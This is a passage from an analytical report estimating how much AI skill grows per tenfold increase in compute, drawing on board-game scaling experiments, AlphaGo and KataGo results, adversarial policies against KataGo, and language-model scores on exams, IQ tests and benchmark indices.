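Two findings support this account. First, the Connect Four agents judged the most common positions most accurately, even though these are the hardest. They come early in the game, and a conventional solver takes far longer to solve them than the rarer, later ones. Second, when the researchers varied how randomly the agents chose their moves, which altered how often different positions occurred, the exponent for network size also changed. It did so even over a range where the agents stayed just as likely to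 choose the best move.

The explanation is incomplete, though. The theory predicts that the two exponents change in proportion for language models, but they didn't do so here, and positions in a game aren't independent pieces of knowledge. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that nobody yet has a full theory connecting how often positions occur to Elo ratings.

The regular trend fails in checkers and in Oware, a game in which players capture seeds from rows of pits. In both, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The agents hadn't reached perfect play, because Oware agents with other training settings achieved higher ratings. Players in both games keep removing pieces, so many games pass through the same few nearly empty positions, which become about as common as the openings. Larger Oware networks predicted these endings better and the openings worse. The largest one improved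 on the openings early in training and then lost some of that skill. The gain on endings was worth less than the loss on openings, since even a weak agent can find the right move in a simple ending by searching.

Removing late positions from the training data didn't solve the problem, so those positions can't be the whole cause. In their earlier paper, Neumann and Gros mention a similar failure on a toy problem, which disappeared when they let a new network replace the old one only after it had proved stronger. If the same is true of Oware, its larger agents got worse because of a correctable fault in the training method.

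### Games without an opponent

Most tasks outside board games have no opponent to beat. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the same regularity holds for single agents that learn by trial and reward (reinforcement learning). They used two video games that generate new levels automatically, Starpilot (a space shooter) and Craftax (a game of exploration and combat).

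The researchers had to calculate the Elo ratings from imaginary matches. Every agent played the same 1,024 reserved levels. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a level counted as the winner, and equal scores counted as a draw. The researchers set the rating of an agent that acts at random to zero. They used ratings because average scores in the games rise unevenly with compute and extrapolated much worse.

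Using training runs of 10^15 to 10^17 operations, the researchers fitted slopes of 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. They then tested the fitted lines on larger runs, a check that neither Jones nor Neumann and Gros made in this form. At 10^18 operations, the prediction was 41 points too high for Starpilot and 45 too low for Craftax. At 10^19, it was about 80 points too high for both. With the network sizes their formula recommended, the last tenfold increase added 210 points in Starpilot but only 123 in Craftax. That could be the start of a plateau, but one budget per game is too little to tell.

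At much smaller budgets in Craftax, a larger network fell behind a smaller one for a while, then overtook it again. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents were giving up fighting to learn how to enter the dungeon, and swapping one skill for another doesn't require a larger network. They doubt that a single scaling law holds for every environment.

The table converts the slopes into expected scores.

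| Game | Elo per OOM | Exponent | Score with 2× compute | Score with 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 510 | 1.28 | 71% | 95% |
| Best of independent attempts (theory) | 400 | 1 | 67% | 91% |
| Chess, historical regression | 242 | 0.61 | 60% | 80% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 0.60 | 60% | 80% |
| Craftax | 224 | 0.56 | 60% | 78% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |
| Oware (large agents trained badly) | 148 | 0.37 | 56% | 70% |

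It is probably a coincidence that several slopes lie between 220 and 242. The chess figure reflects search speed and software, while the others reflect training compute. Elo differences also depend on how often chance lets the weaker side win. In Starpilot, for example, a level's layout may happen to suit the weaker agent, and the Connect Four agents chose their moves with a little randomness to avoid repeating the same games.

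None of these experiments rated a human population, so their slopes can't be converted into SDs. Applying Grace's chess figure of 300 points per SD to Hex would give 1.7 SDs per OOM, but Hex players may vary more or less in skill than chess players do. The experiments also don't show where people would fall on the curve. On a small board, they may be at the top. For example, no amount of compute could produce an agent that plays better than someone who had learned to play Connect Four perfectly.

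## Go: from strong amateur to beyond the champions

Unlike the small board games, Go has a large population of rated human players. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Amateur ranks start at about 30 kyu for beginners and improve down to 1 kyu, then rise from 1 dan to 7 dan for strong players. Professionals have a separate dan scale that ends at 9.

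Among amateurs, a gap of one rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player puts on the board before the game begins. A stone is worth more Elo points at higher levels. A strong amateur, gennan, estimates in the forum thread *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines* that a rank spans about 50 points around 10 kyu, 100 around 1 dan and 200 around 7 dan.

### Thirty years among amateurs, nineteen months among professionals

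The first Go program dates from 1968, and by 1987 programs were better than human beginners, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). The early skill levels are informed guesses, because programs then didn't play in tournaments. By 2011 the program Zen had reached amateur 5 dan. In January 2015 Grace still described Go programs as "not yet superhuman, but getting close".

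In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by 5 games to 0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by 4 to 1, and in May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by 3 to 0. Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman play, but only 19 months of that passed between the first win over a professional and the win over Ke Jie.

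Three games are too few to establish who is the better player, so Grace adds that a newer version, AlphaGo Zero, won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. If the older version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, AlphaGo Zero should beat him more than half the time. This assumes that differences in strength add up from one pair of players to the next, as they do in Elo ratings.

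### What changed between the versions

The table lists the chips each version used during matches, from Google DeepMind (2017), and its rating, from the AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues). GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

| Version | Best-known result | Match hardware | Elo rating |
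|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat Ke Jie, May 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master, October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master was 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee and used a twelfth as many TPUs, so faster match hardware probably doesn't explain the gain. Most of it came from better networks and training.

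The first two versions of AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to estimate who was winning. They also judged positions by playing out the rest of the game quickly and roughly. Both learned from human games first, then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Lee, the second version, had larger networks and trained for longer than the first. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and the playouts, and combined the two networks into one.

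Silver and colleagues measured two of the design changes separately. Using a residual network, in which some connections skip layers so that much deeper networks can learn, added over 600 points. Merging the two networks added about 600 more. Together, these gains slightly exceed the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. The chip counts don't measure the compute used in training, so we can't use the four versions to calculate the gain per OOM of training compute.

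### AlphaGo Zero's training curve

A single training run does allow a rough calculation. In its first run, AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, simulating 1,600 continuations before each move. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100 games to 0 after 72 hours (*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, 2017). A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced the version rated 5,185.

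Greenblatt read two points off the curve for a run of this kind. At hour 15 the program's rating was about 2,400, which he equates with the 1,000th-best human player. At hour 40 its rating was about 4,000, somewhat better than the best human player. If the hardware ran at a constant rate, compute grew by a factor of 40/15, or about 2.7, which is 0.43 orders of magnitude.

If skill among 100,000 players follows a normal curve, the 1,000th-best player (the top 1%) is 2.33 SDs above the mean and the best (one in 100,000) is 4.26 SDs above it. Dividing the difference of 1.9 SDs by 0.43 OOMs gives about 4.5 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt assumes between 100,000 and 1 million players and rounds the result to "closer to 4".

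| Number of players | 1,000th-best, SDs above mean | Best, SDs above mean | Difference | SD per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.28 | 3.72 | 2.44 | 5.7 |
| 100,000 | 2.33 | 4.26 | 1.94 | 4.6 |
| 1 million | 3.09 | 4.75 | 1.66 | 3.9 |
| 10 million | 3.72 | 5.20 | 1.48 | 3.5 |

A thousandfold change in the assumed number of players changes the answer by less than a factor of two. How we read the graph matters about as much. The 1.9 SDs would work out to 3.6 SDs per OOM if the program reached 2,400 at hour 12, and 6.3 if it did so at hour 20.

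The estimate depends heavily on how Elo points are converted to SDs. If a gain of 1,600 points equals 1.9 SDs, each SD is about 840 points, nearly three times Grace's figure of 300 for chess. At 300 points per SD, the same gain would be 5.3 SDs, or more than 12 per OOM. Ranks are probably the safer basis, since they at least refer to actual Go players.

### Why the slope is probably too steep

Between hours 15 and 40, the Go agent gained Elo at a rate of about 3,750 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 510 for the best Hex agents. Extra compute may improve play more in Go than in Hex, but the Hex figure compares separate agents, each the strongest for its compute budget, while the Go figure compares two points in one agent's training.

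Greenblatt gives two reasons why that can make progress look faster than it was. Developers usually reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) as a run goes on, and this often brings a burst of improvement. A snapshot from the middle of a long run may therefore be weaker than the final agent from a shorter run planned for only that much compute.

The other reason is the size of the network. The larger network of the 40-day run seems to have needed more compute than the smaller one to reach both 2,400 and 4,000. An even smaller network might have reached 2,400 with even less compute. If it needed only a third of the compute, the distance between the two levels would grow from 0.43 to 0.90 OOMs, and the slope would fall to 2.1 SDs per OOM.

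Greenblatt also observes that AI progressed through the human range more slowly than 4 SDs per OOM would predict, and guesses, from circumstantial evidence only, that the original AlphaGo did too. He settles on 2 to 4 SDs per OOM for AlphaGo Zero. His overall estimate, on which Go had limited influence, is much lower, at a little over 1.

### Ratings among programs and games against people

Ratings from games among programs also may not carry over to games against people, an objection Greenblatt doesn't raise. Another participant in *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines* points out that programs play more consistently than people. When players are erratic, the better one often loses through a blunder. Steady players blunder less, so a small advantage decides nearly every game. The same improvement in move quality can therefore produce a larger rating difference among programs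 than among people.

In July 2026, KataGo, an open-source program that learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did, played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin received two handicap stones. Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose two because he thought people could no longer win without a handicap and three stones would favour him. He lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points of territory (Korea JoongAng Daily, *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*), and won the third by 11.5.

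*truth from zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 Elo points above the best human players, and KataGo's creator judged in 2020 that his program was probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero. At 200 Elo points per rank, a lead of 1,500 would be seven or eight ranks. But gennan counts 14 points of territory per rank, so Shin's head start, worth about 18 points, was only 1.3 ranks. These figures probably differ partly because a rank is far wider than 200 Elo points at this level, and partly because ratings from games among programs exaggerate their lead over people.

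Three games are a small sample, and Shin wasn't confident that he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones. He had studied the program for months and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Shin noticed that the program "doesn't take desperate risks" when it is behind, which may make it worse at recovering from a handicap against a fallible opponent.

The best human players have also improved since 2016, partly by learning from Go programs, so the top of the human range is now a higher standard for measuring those programs. The professional Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times, for *Humans strike back* (2026), that without ten years of learning from AI, people would have struggled against it even with three handicap stones.

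### How much of the strength came from search

AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 was measured with search. When Silver and colleagues had the network choose moves without looking ahead, its rating was 3,055. That is close to AlphaGo Fan, which ran on 176 GPUs, but roughly 600 points below the best human players on the scale that *truth from zero* uses. Search added 2,130 points, which took the program from professional to superhuman level.

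The paper doesn't test intermediate amounts of search, but its time limits allow a rough estimate of the gain per OOM of inference compute. During the first run, 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds. The rated games allowed 5 seconds a move, enough for about 20,000 simulations at that speed, or 10,000 if the deeper network took twice as long. Either number is about four OOMs more inference compute than a single evaluation. The gain was 2,130 points, or about 530 per OOM, compared with 319 per OOM for the chess network in the previous section. Both rates are averages between two endpoints.

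Every rating on the training curve belongs to a network with search, so the curve combines improvement in the network with improvement in the search it guides. Greenblatt thinks the returns to training might be closer to 1 SD per OOM if the program could not search during play, but he offers no calculation for that. Testing it would take ratings of the network without search throughout training, since the final network's rating alone is not enough. In Hex, developers can trade training for search, but the rate there may not apply to Go.

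### Ten stones, ten doublings

A slower estimate starts from handicap stones instead of Elo ratings. A participant in the discussion under *inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models* guessed that if everyone trained extensively at Go, the median person could reach a few dan as an amateur, and about ten stones would separate an unusually weak player from the best in the world. He also guessed that doubling the size of the network was worth about one stone around AlphaZero's size and strength. Ten stones would then take ten doublings, a factor of 1,024, or about three OOMs of model size.

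Another participant credits "Paul" with a cost calculation from earlier in the same exchange, so the commenter is probably Paul Christiano, who offered the prizes for chess experiments. He called the figure a rough guess and gave no data for it.

Comparing it with Greenblatt's estimate requires two more assumptions. The first is that the ten stones span seven SDs, the width Grace used for chess, which gives 2.3 SDs per OOM of model size. The second is that Go follows the rule Neumann and Gros found in Connect Four and Pentago for how much more training a larger network needs. By that rule, three OOMs of model size require about 4.8 OOMs of training compute. Skill then rises by about 1.5 SDs per OOM of training compute, roughly a third of the figure from AlphaGo Zero's curve. At 200 Elo points per stone, that is about 415 points per OOM, between the slopes for Connect Four and Hex.

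The estimate's weak point is its assumption that a doubling is worth a full stone throughout the range. Christiano's guess applies near the top, where a stone is worth many Elo points. If each doubling adds a constant 200 Elo points and the ten stones average 150 points each, the range takes 7.5 doublings, a factor of about 180 instead of 1,000. The estimate then rises to 1.9 SDs per OOM of training compute, still well below 4.

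If crossing the range of trained players takes a few orders of magnitude, there must be another explanation for how AlphaGo went from beating Fan Hui to beating Ke Jie in 19 months. The same commenter attributes such rapid crossings mostly to a sudden increase in research effort. Go programs had been small projects until DeepMind put a large team and a lot of hardware behind one. He doubts that a similar increase would carry general AI across the human range as abruptly, because investment would already be high when it reached the level of an average person, leaving less room to increase it quickly.

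### Losing to a simple strategy

A Go program can play far better than the champions on average and still lose to an opponent whom ordinary amateurs can beat. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to find weaknesses in KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. It won by letting KataGo surround a small group of its stones and then surrounding the ring that KataGo had formed. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

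More search helped only partly. With 10 million simulations per move, KataGo still lost more than 70% of the games. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without help from a computer. Press accounts of Shin's wins describe a memorised opening of more than 50 moves and a well-timed attack on a large group, rather than this method.

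The defences researchers have tried since then stop the known attack but not new ones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three. KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training, but a newly trained attacker beat that version in 91% of games. The researchers then trained a version through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a new attacker won 81%. They also replaced the network with a vision transformer, a design borrowed from image recognition, and the attacker won 78%. Most of the successful attacks were again variations on the surrounded ring.

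A single rating can't represent these results. A 97% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points, which would place the attacker far above KataGo and every human champion, yet the attacker loses to amateurs who play normally. The SDs per OOM in Go therefore measure strength against ordinary opponents, and a program can gain several SDs and still have a weakness that a determined amateur can exploit.

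## Language models on examinations designed for people

Examinations allow comparisons between AI and people in fields such as law, mathematics and biology. Many exam organisers publish how thousands of people scored, so a model's score can be converted into a percentile among human test-takers, and then into standard deviations.

### From percentiles to SDs

The calculation takes two models that sat the same exam:

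SD per OOM = (z(newer model) − z(older model)) / OOMs between them

Here z is the model's percentile converted to SDs above the human average, assuming a normal distribution. The 50th percentile is 0 SDs, the 84th is 1 and the 98th is about 2.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, at about the 40th percentile on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and a text-only version of its successor GPT-4 at about the 83rd. In a normal distribution, these percentiles are 0.25 standard deviations (SDs) below the mean and 0.95 SDs above it, so GPT-4 gained 1.2 SDs. If it had 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute than GPT-3.5, the gain was 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM.

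In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt made this comparison on five exams. He used the text-only GPT-4 because GPT-3.5 couldn't process images. The GRE is a test for admission to graduate school, and AP calculus is an exam for advanced high school students.

| Exam | GPT-4's gain in SDs | SD per OOM, if 1 OOM apart | SD per OOM, if 1.5 OOMs apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
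| SAT, reading and maths | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| GRE quantitative | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| AP calculus | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The range of 1 to 1.5 OOMs is an estimate, since OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model. Greenblatt infers that GPT-3.5 was roughly ten times smaller than GPT-4 and trained for about as long, based on an estimate that it took about a tenth of the compute and on its release price, which was about a twentieth of GPT-4's. Dividing the same compute differently between model size and training length would have produced a better model, so GPT-3.5 was probably somewhat more than one OOM behind in effective compute.

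He rounds the result to about 1 SD per OOM. The gain on AP calculus is almost four times the gain on the SAT, although the same two models took both exams. Part of that difference comes from coarse grading, since AP exams have only five grades. GPT-3.5 received the lowest, which covers the bottom 7% of students, and GPT-4 received the second highest, which covers the 43rd to the 59th percentile. The midpoints of those bands give a gain of about 1.8 SDs. The smallest gain consistent with the grades is 1.3 SDs, and there is no upper limit because the lowest grade extends down to the 0th percentile.

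### Virology questions and IQ tests

Two later series cover more models over a longer period. The Virology Capabilities Test compares models with practising virologists, who answer questions matched to their own specialities. These virologists represent a profession much more closely than the students who take the SAT do.

| Model | Release | Questions correct | Percentile among experts | SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
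| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 16.8% | 43rd | −0.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 25.4% | 61st | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 26.9% | 69th | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75th | 0.67 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35.4% | 89th | 1.23 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94th | 1.55 |

A straight line through these results rises by 1.1 standard deviations a year. The slope is 0.9 in some versions of the calculation, which date GPT-4 Turbo to June 2023, five months before OpenAI released it.

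Converting a yearly rate into SDs per OOM requires assuming how fast effective compute grew. At Greenblatt's figure of about 1.2 OOMs a year, the virology series gives 0.75 to 0.95 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt's figure describes AI progress as a whole, but the six models come from three companies whose budgets may have grown, and methods improved, at different rates.

Progress also wasn't steady. Almost a third of the total gain came in the six weeks between the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, an OpenAI model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Overall effective compute can't have made a third of its growth over the series in those six weeks. o1 used a new kind of training and more inference compute, and an average over the whole series counts the resulting gains as the product of ordinary growth in effective compute.

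The comparison group had only about three dozen experts. If one more of them had beaten o3, its percentile would have fallen from 94 to about 92, and its lead over the average expert from 1.55 to 1.4 SDs. If a model beat every expert, its lead couldn't be measured this way, because the 100th percentile doesn't correspond to a finite number of SDs.

TrackingAI, a project by the journalist Maxim Lott, gives models IQ tests. IQ scales set the human average at 100 and one SD at 15 points. On the project's offline test, whose questions aren't published on the internet, the leading models rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by the first half of 2026, roughly 15 to 20 points a year. That is 1.0 to 1.3 SDs a year, or 0.8 to 1.1 SDs per OOM if effective compute again grew by 1.2 OOMs a year.

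All three comparisons therefore give about 1 SD per OOM, but they aren't fully independent. The virology and IQ figures rely on the same estimate of compute growth, and both would fall by a fifth if the true rate were 1.5 OOMs a year.

### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

A single exam is informative only while models score somewhere between the bottom and the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining dozens of tests of different difficulty. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the statistical method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model has one number for its capability, and each benchmark (a standard test for AI) has one for its difficulty and one for its slope:

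expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the same curve as the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the second player. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement takes about 13 points.

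Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models' scores link the tests they took. It uses only benchmark scores and makes no assumption about how capability depends on compute or release date, which avoids the circularity in some measures of effective compute.

The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's analysis of data from September 2026. GPT-4, the best model in March 2023, scores 126. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.

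The faster rate may not apply to every kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several growth curves to four measures of progress. Three showed an acceleration, but they lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore use reinforcement learning. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed none. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers hadn't focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of earlier data, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

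### What an OOM adds to the index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, estimates how capability rises with training compute. It uses three families of Meta's models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Each family has four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, so differences within a family come mostly from compute. This is the closest that language models come to the controlled experiments on Hex.

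On the paper's original scale, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units each time training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). A tenfold increase is 2.3 such steps, or 0.39 units. The index later rescaled these units so that the 0.84 units between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 became 20 points. A tenfold increase in training compute therefore adds about 9 points on the index, with a range of 7 to 11 across the three families.

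The current index shows a similar but less consistent pattern. In Epoch AI's table, the largest LLaMA 2 model scores 15 points higher than the smallest, which has a tenth of the parameters and was trained on the same amount of text. The largest LLaMA 3.1 model is about 50 times the size of the smallest, or 1.7 OOMs, but scores less than 14 points higher, or 8 per OOM. Ho and colleagues also found the lowest slope for LLaMA 3.1 and couldn't explain it. Returns may be shrinking at higher compute, but three families from one company are too few to establish that.

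At 9 points per OOM, gaining 14 points a year with an unchanged recipe would take 1.5 OOMs of additional training compute a year, somewhat more than Greenblatt's 1.2. The paper attributes more than half of the growth in its own data to better algorithms, which reduced the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. The uncertainty is very large, with estimates for single families ranging from no reduction to a factor of 50.

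### Why the index has no human scale

Points on Epoch AI's index don't correspond to human SDs. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and no group of people determines where 100 lies or how large a point is. Epoch compares the index to an IQ test because both aim to measure a broad underlying ability, but warns that absolute values are meaningless by themselves. GPT-5's score of 150 therefore doesn't place it 3.3 SDs above the average person, as an IQ of 150 would.

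The exams give a rough conversion between the two scales. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-3.5 at 118.6 and GPT-4 at 125.8, a gap of about 7 points. Those two models were 1.2 SDs apart on Greenblatt's exams, so one SD corresponded to about 6 points. The table repeats the calculation for the other two series. For the IQ series, it uses the leading model on the index at each end.

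| Comparison | SDs gained | Index points gained | Points per SD | SD per OOM, at 9 points per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, five exams | 1.2 | 7 | 6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo to o3, virology | 1.7 | 21 | 12 | 0.7 |
| Early 2024 to mid-2026, IQ test | 2.3 | 35 | 15 | 0.6 |

This method doesn't require an estimate of yearly compute growth, and its results are still within about a factor of two of 1 SD per OOM. But one SD corresponds to more than twice as many index points in the last row as in the first. The first row is weak evidence because Epoch's 90% intervals for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overlap. The other two rows include the reasoning models, which improved most in mathematics and programming. If they improved less in virology or on IQ puzzles, the index would rise faster than the scores on those tests.

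Several groups have tried to tie such scales directly to human performance. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human results to the benchmark scores behind the index, so that groups of people receive capability scores just as models do. The lab's paper, *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, notes that the human data are sparse and were collected inconsistently across levels of difficulty.

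*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes 18 scales of ability and knowledge, with levels defined by how much of the world's population could succeed at a task. Nearly everyone succeeds at level 0, and each further level divides the number who succeed by a constant factor. If the factor were ten, level 5 would correspond to one person in 100,000, or about 4.3 SDs above the mean, and every level would be a tenfold improvement in rank. Because nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, the researchers had a language model use the results and demographics of people who took existing tests to estimate how everyone else would perform. The scales therefore depend partly on the model's estimates.

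According to Epoch AI, 5 points on the index corresponded, at its launch, to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, that the model completes half the time. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. The horizon measures how long a task models can complete, and is little evidence of how a model ranks among the people who do such tasks.

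### Passing the human average on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a newer, harder version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the test, tried the puzzles on several hundred members of the public, who scored 60% on average.

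In April 2025, o3 scored about 3%. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 69% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 77%. Models went from near zero to above the human average in ten months. The human average is the score at 0 SDs, but measuring the jump in SDs also requires knowing how widely people's scores vary.

General progress explains only part of this. On Epoch AI's index, Gemini 3.1 Pro is 7.5 points above o3. If ARC-AGI-2 had the same slope as the first ARC-AGI, that gain would have multiplied the odds of solving a puzzle by about five and raised a score of 3% to 13%. The actual score was six times as high. Either the new version has a much steeper slope, or models improved at these puzzles much faster than they did in general.

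There are good reasons to suspect the latter. A computer can check the puzzles' answers, which suits reinforcement learning. Developers have also built better procedures around existing models. *ARC Prize 2025 Results and Analysis* reports that the start-up Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by having the model repeatedly propose a solution, check it and revise it. Poetiq did not train the model further, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31, so the gain came from both a better procedure and about 1.6 OOMs more spending on inference.

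The foundation also found signs that models had already been trained on puzzles in this format. Its instructions present the grids as numbers and don't mention colours, yet Gemini 3's reasoning used the correct ARC colour for each number. The test puzzles weren't public, but a model trained on many similar ones has an advantage over the members of the public who took the test.

### Questions the model has seen before

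TrackingAI's results suggest how much familiarity with published questions can raise a model's score. In April 2025, o3 scored 136 on the Norwegian Mensa test, which anyone can take online, but 116 on the offline test. The two tests may differ in other ways, but the 20-point gap is 1.3 SDs, as much as the exams suggest a model gains from a tenfold increase in compute.

The error in the SD per OOM depends on whether memorisation helped one model more than the other. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both memorised the same share of the LSAT, their percentiles would be too high, but the gap between them might be about right. However, larger models tend to memorise more of their training text, and newer models are trained on text collected later, which can include more published questions. Both effects would make the gap look too wide.

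Developers can also raise scores by training models on tasks that resemble a popular benchmark, without using the actual questions. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can lead the index to overestimate some models. Epoch runs its own evaluations and collects independent ones, partly because developers may report only their best results, but neither practice removes the effect of targeted training.

### Who else sat the exam

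A dispute over GPT-4's bar exam result showed how much the comparison group matters. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced that percentile to figures from the February sitting in Illinois, when many candidates had failed the exam the previous July. He estimated what percentile the same score would earn in other groups of candidates.

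| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile | SDs |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 1.3 |
| July candidates | below 69th | below 0.5 |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | 0.3 |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | −0.05 |

The choice of comparison group thus changes GPT-4's standing by more than one SD. It affects the gap between two models less, because a stronger group lowers the standing of both. But if practising lawyers varied only half as much as LSAT candidates in the skills the LSAT tests, GPT-4's gain of 1.2 SDs would be 2.4 SDs among lawyers, and the number of SDs gained per OOM of compute would double.

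Even experts can be an awkward comparison group. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes eight teams of four or five people who attempted FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The participants were mathematicians with doctorates or students with excellent competition records, but specialists in the subjects of the problems were underrepresented. A model that beats such a team hasn't necessarily beaten the best specialist in any one subject, and its score can't be converted to a percentile among individual people.

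### Ceilings and uneven skills

Once a model reaches the top score on an exam, the exam can't measure further improvement. Greenblatt notes that GPT-4 was already close to the maximum on GRE verbal, so its measured gain of 1.4 SDs may understate its improvement. Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can be expected to reach. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports errors in 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath and 40% of those in the hardest tier. A perfect mathematician might therefore have scored below 60%. Epoch rescales the scores to correct for this, but that works only when a benchmark's error rate is known.

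Uneven skills can also hide progress in the middle of the human range. In a hypothetical example, an exam has two halves that test different skills. The average person gets 50% in both, and someone 1 SD above average gets 84% in both. A model is 2 SDs above average in the first skill and 2 SDs below in the second, so it gets 98% and 2%, and its overall score is an average 50%. If both skills then improve by 1 SD, the scores rise to 99.9% and 16%, or 58% overall. A person with that overall score would be only 0.2 SDs above average.

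The next SD of improvement in both skills would raise the model's measured position by 0.5, and the one after that by 0.7. A constant true gain per OOM would therefore look slow at first and then speed up as the weaker skill reached a level the exam can measure, so the IQ series may understate how fast language models' underlying skills improved.

Language models differ from people, and from each other, in their relative strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than expected from their overall capability, and worse on a benchmark of locating photographs on a map. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 matched the typical successful candidate on the bar exam overall, but reached only about the 15th percentile of successful candidates on the essays, the part of the exam most like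 a lawyer's written work.

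## Reasoning models in programming and mathematics contests

Perfect scores are harder to get in contests than on most exams, because the organisers include problems that even strong contestants fail to solve. This makes contests useful for measuring reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

Reasoning models improve with more compute, both in training and at inference. During training, the developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforcement learning (RL) makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. More inference compute lets the model reason for longer, or produce many answers from which a selection procedure picks the best.

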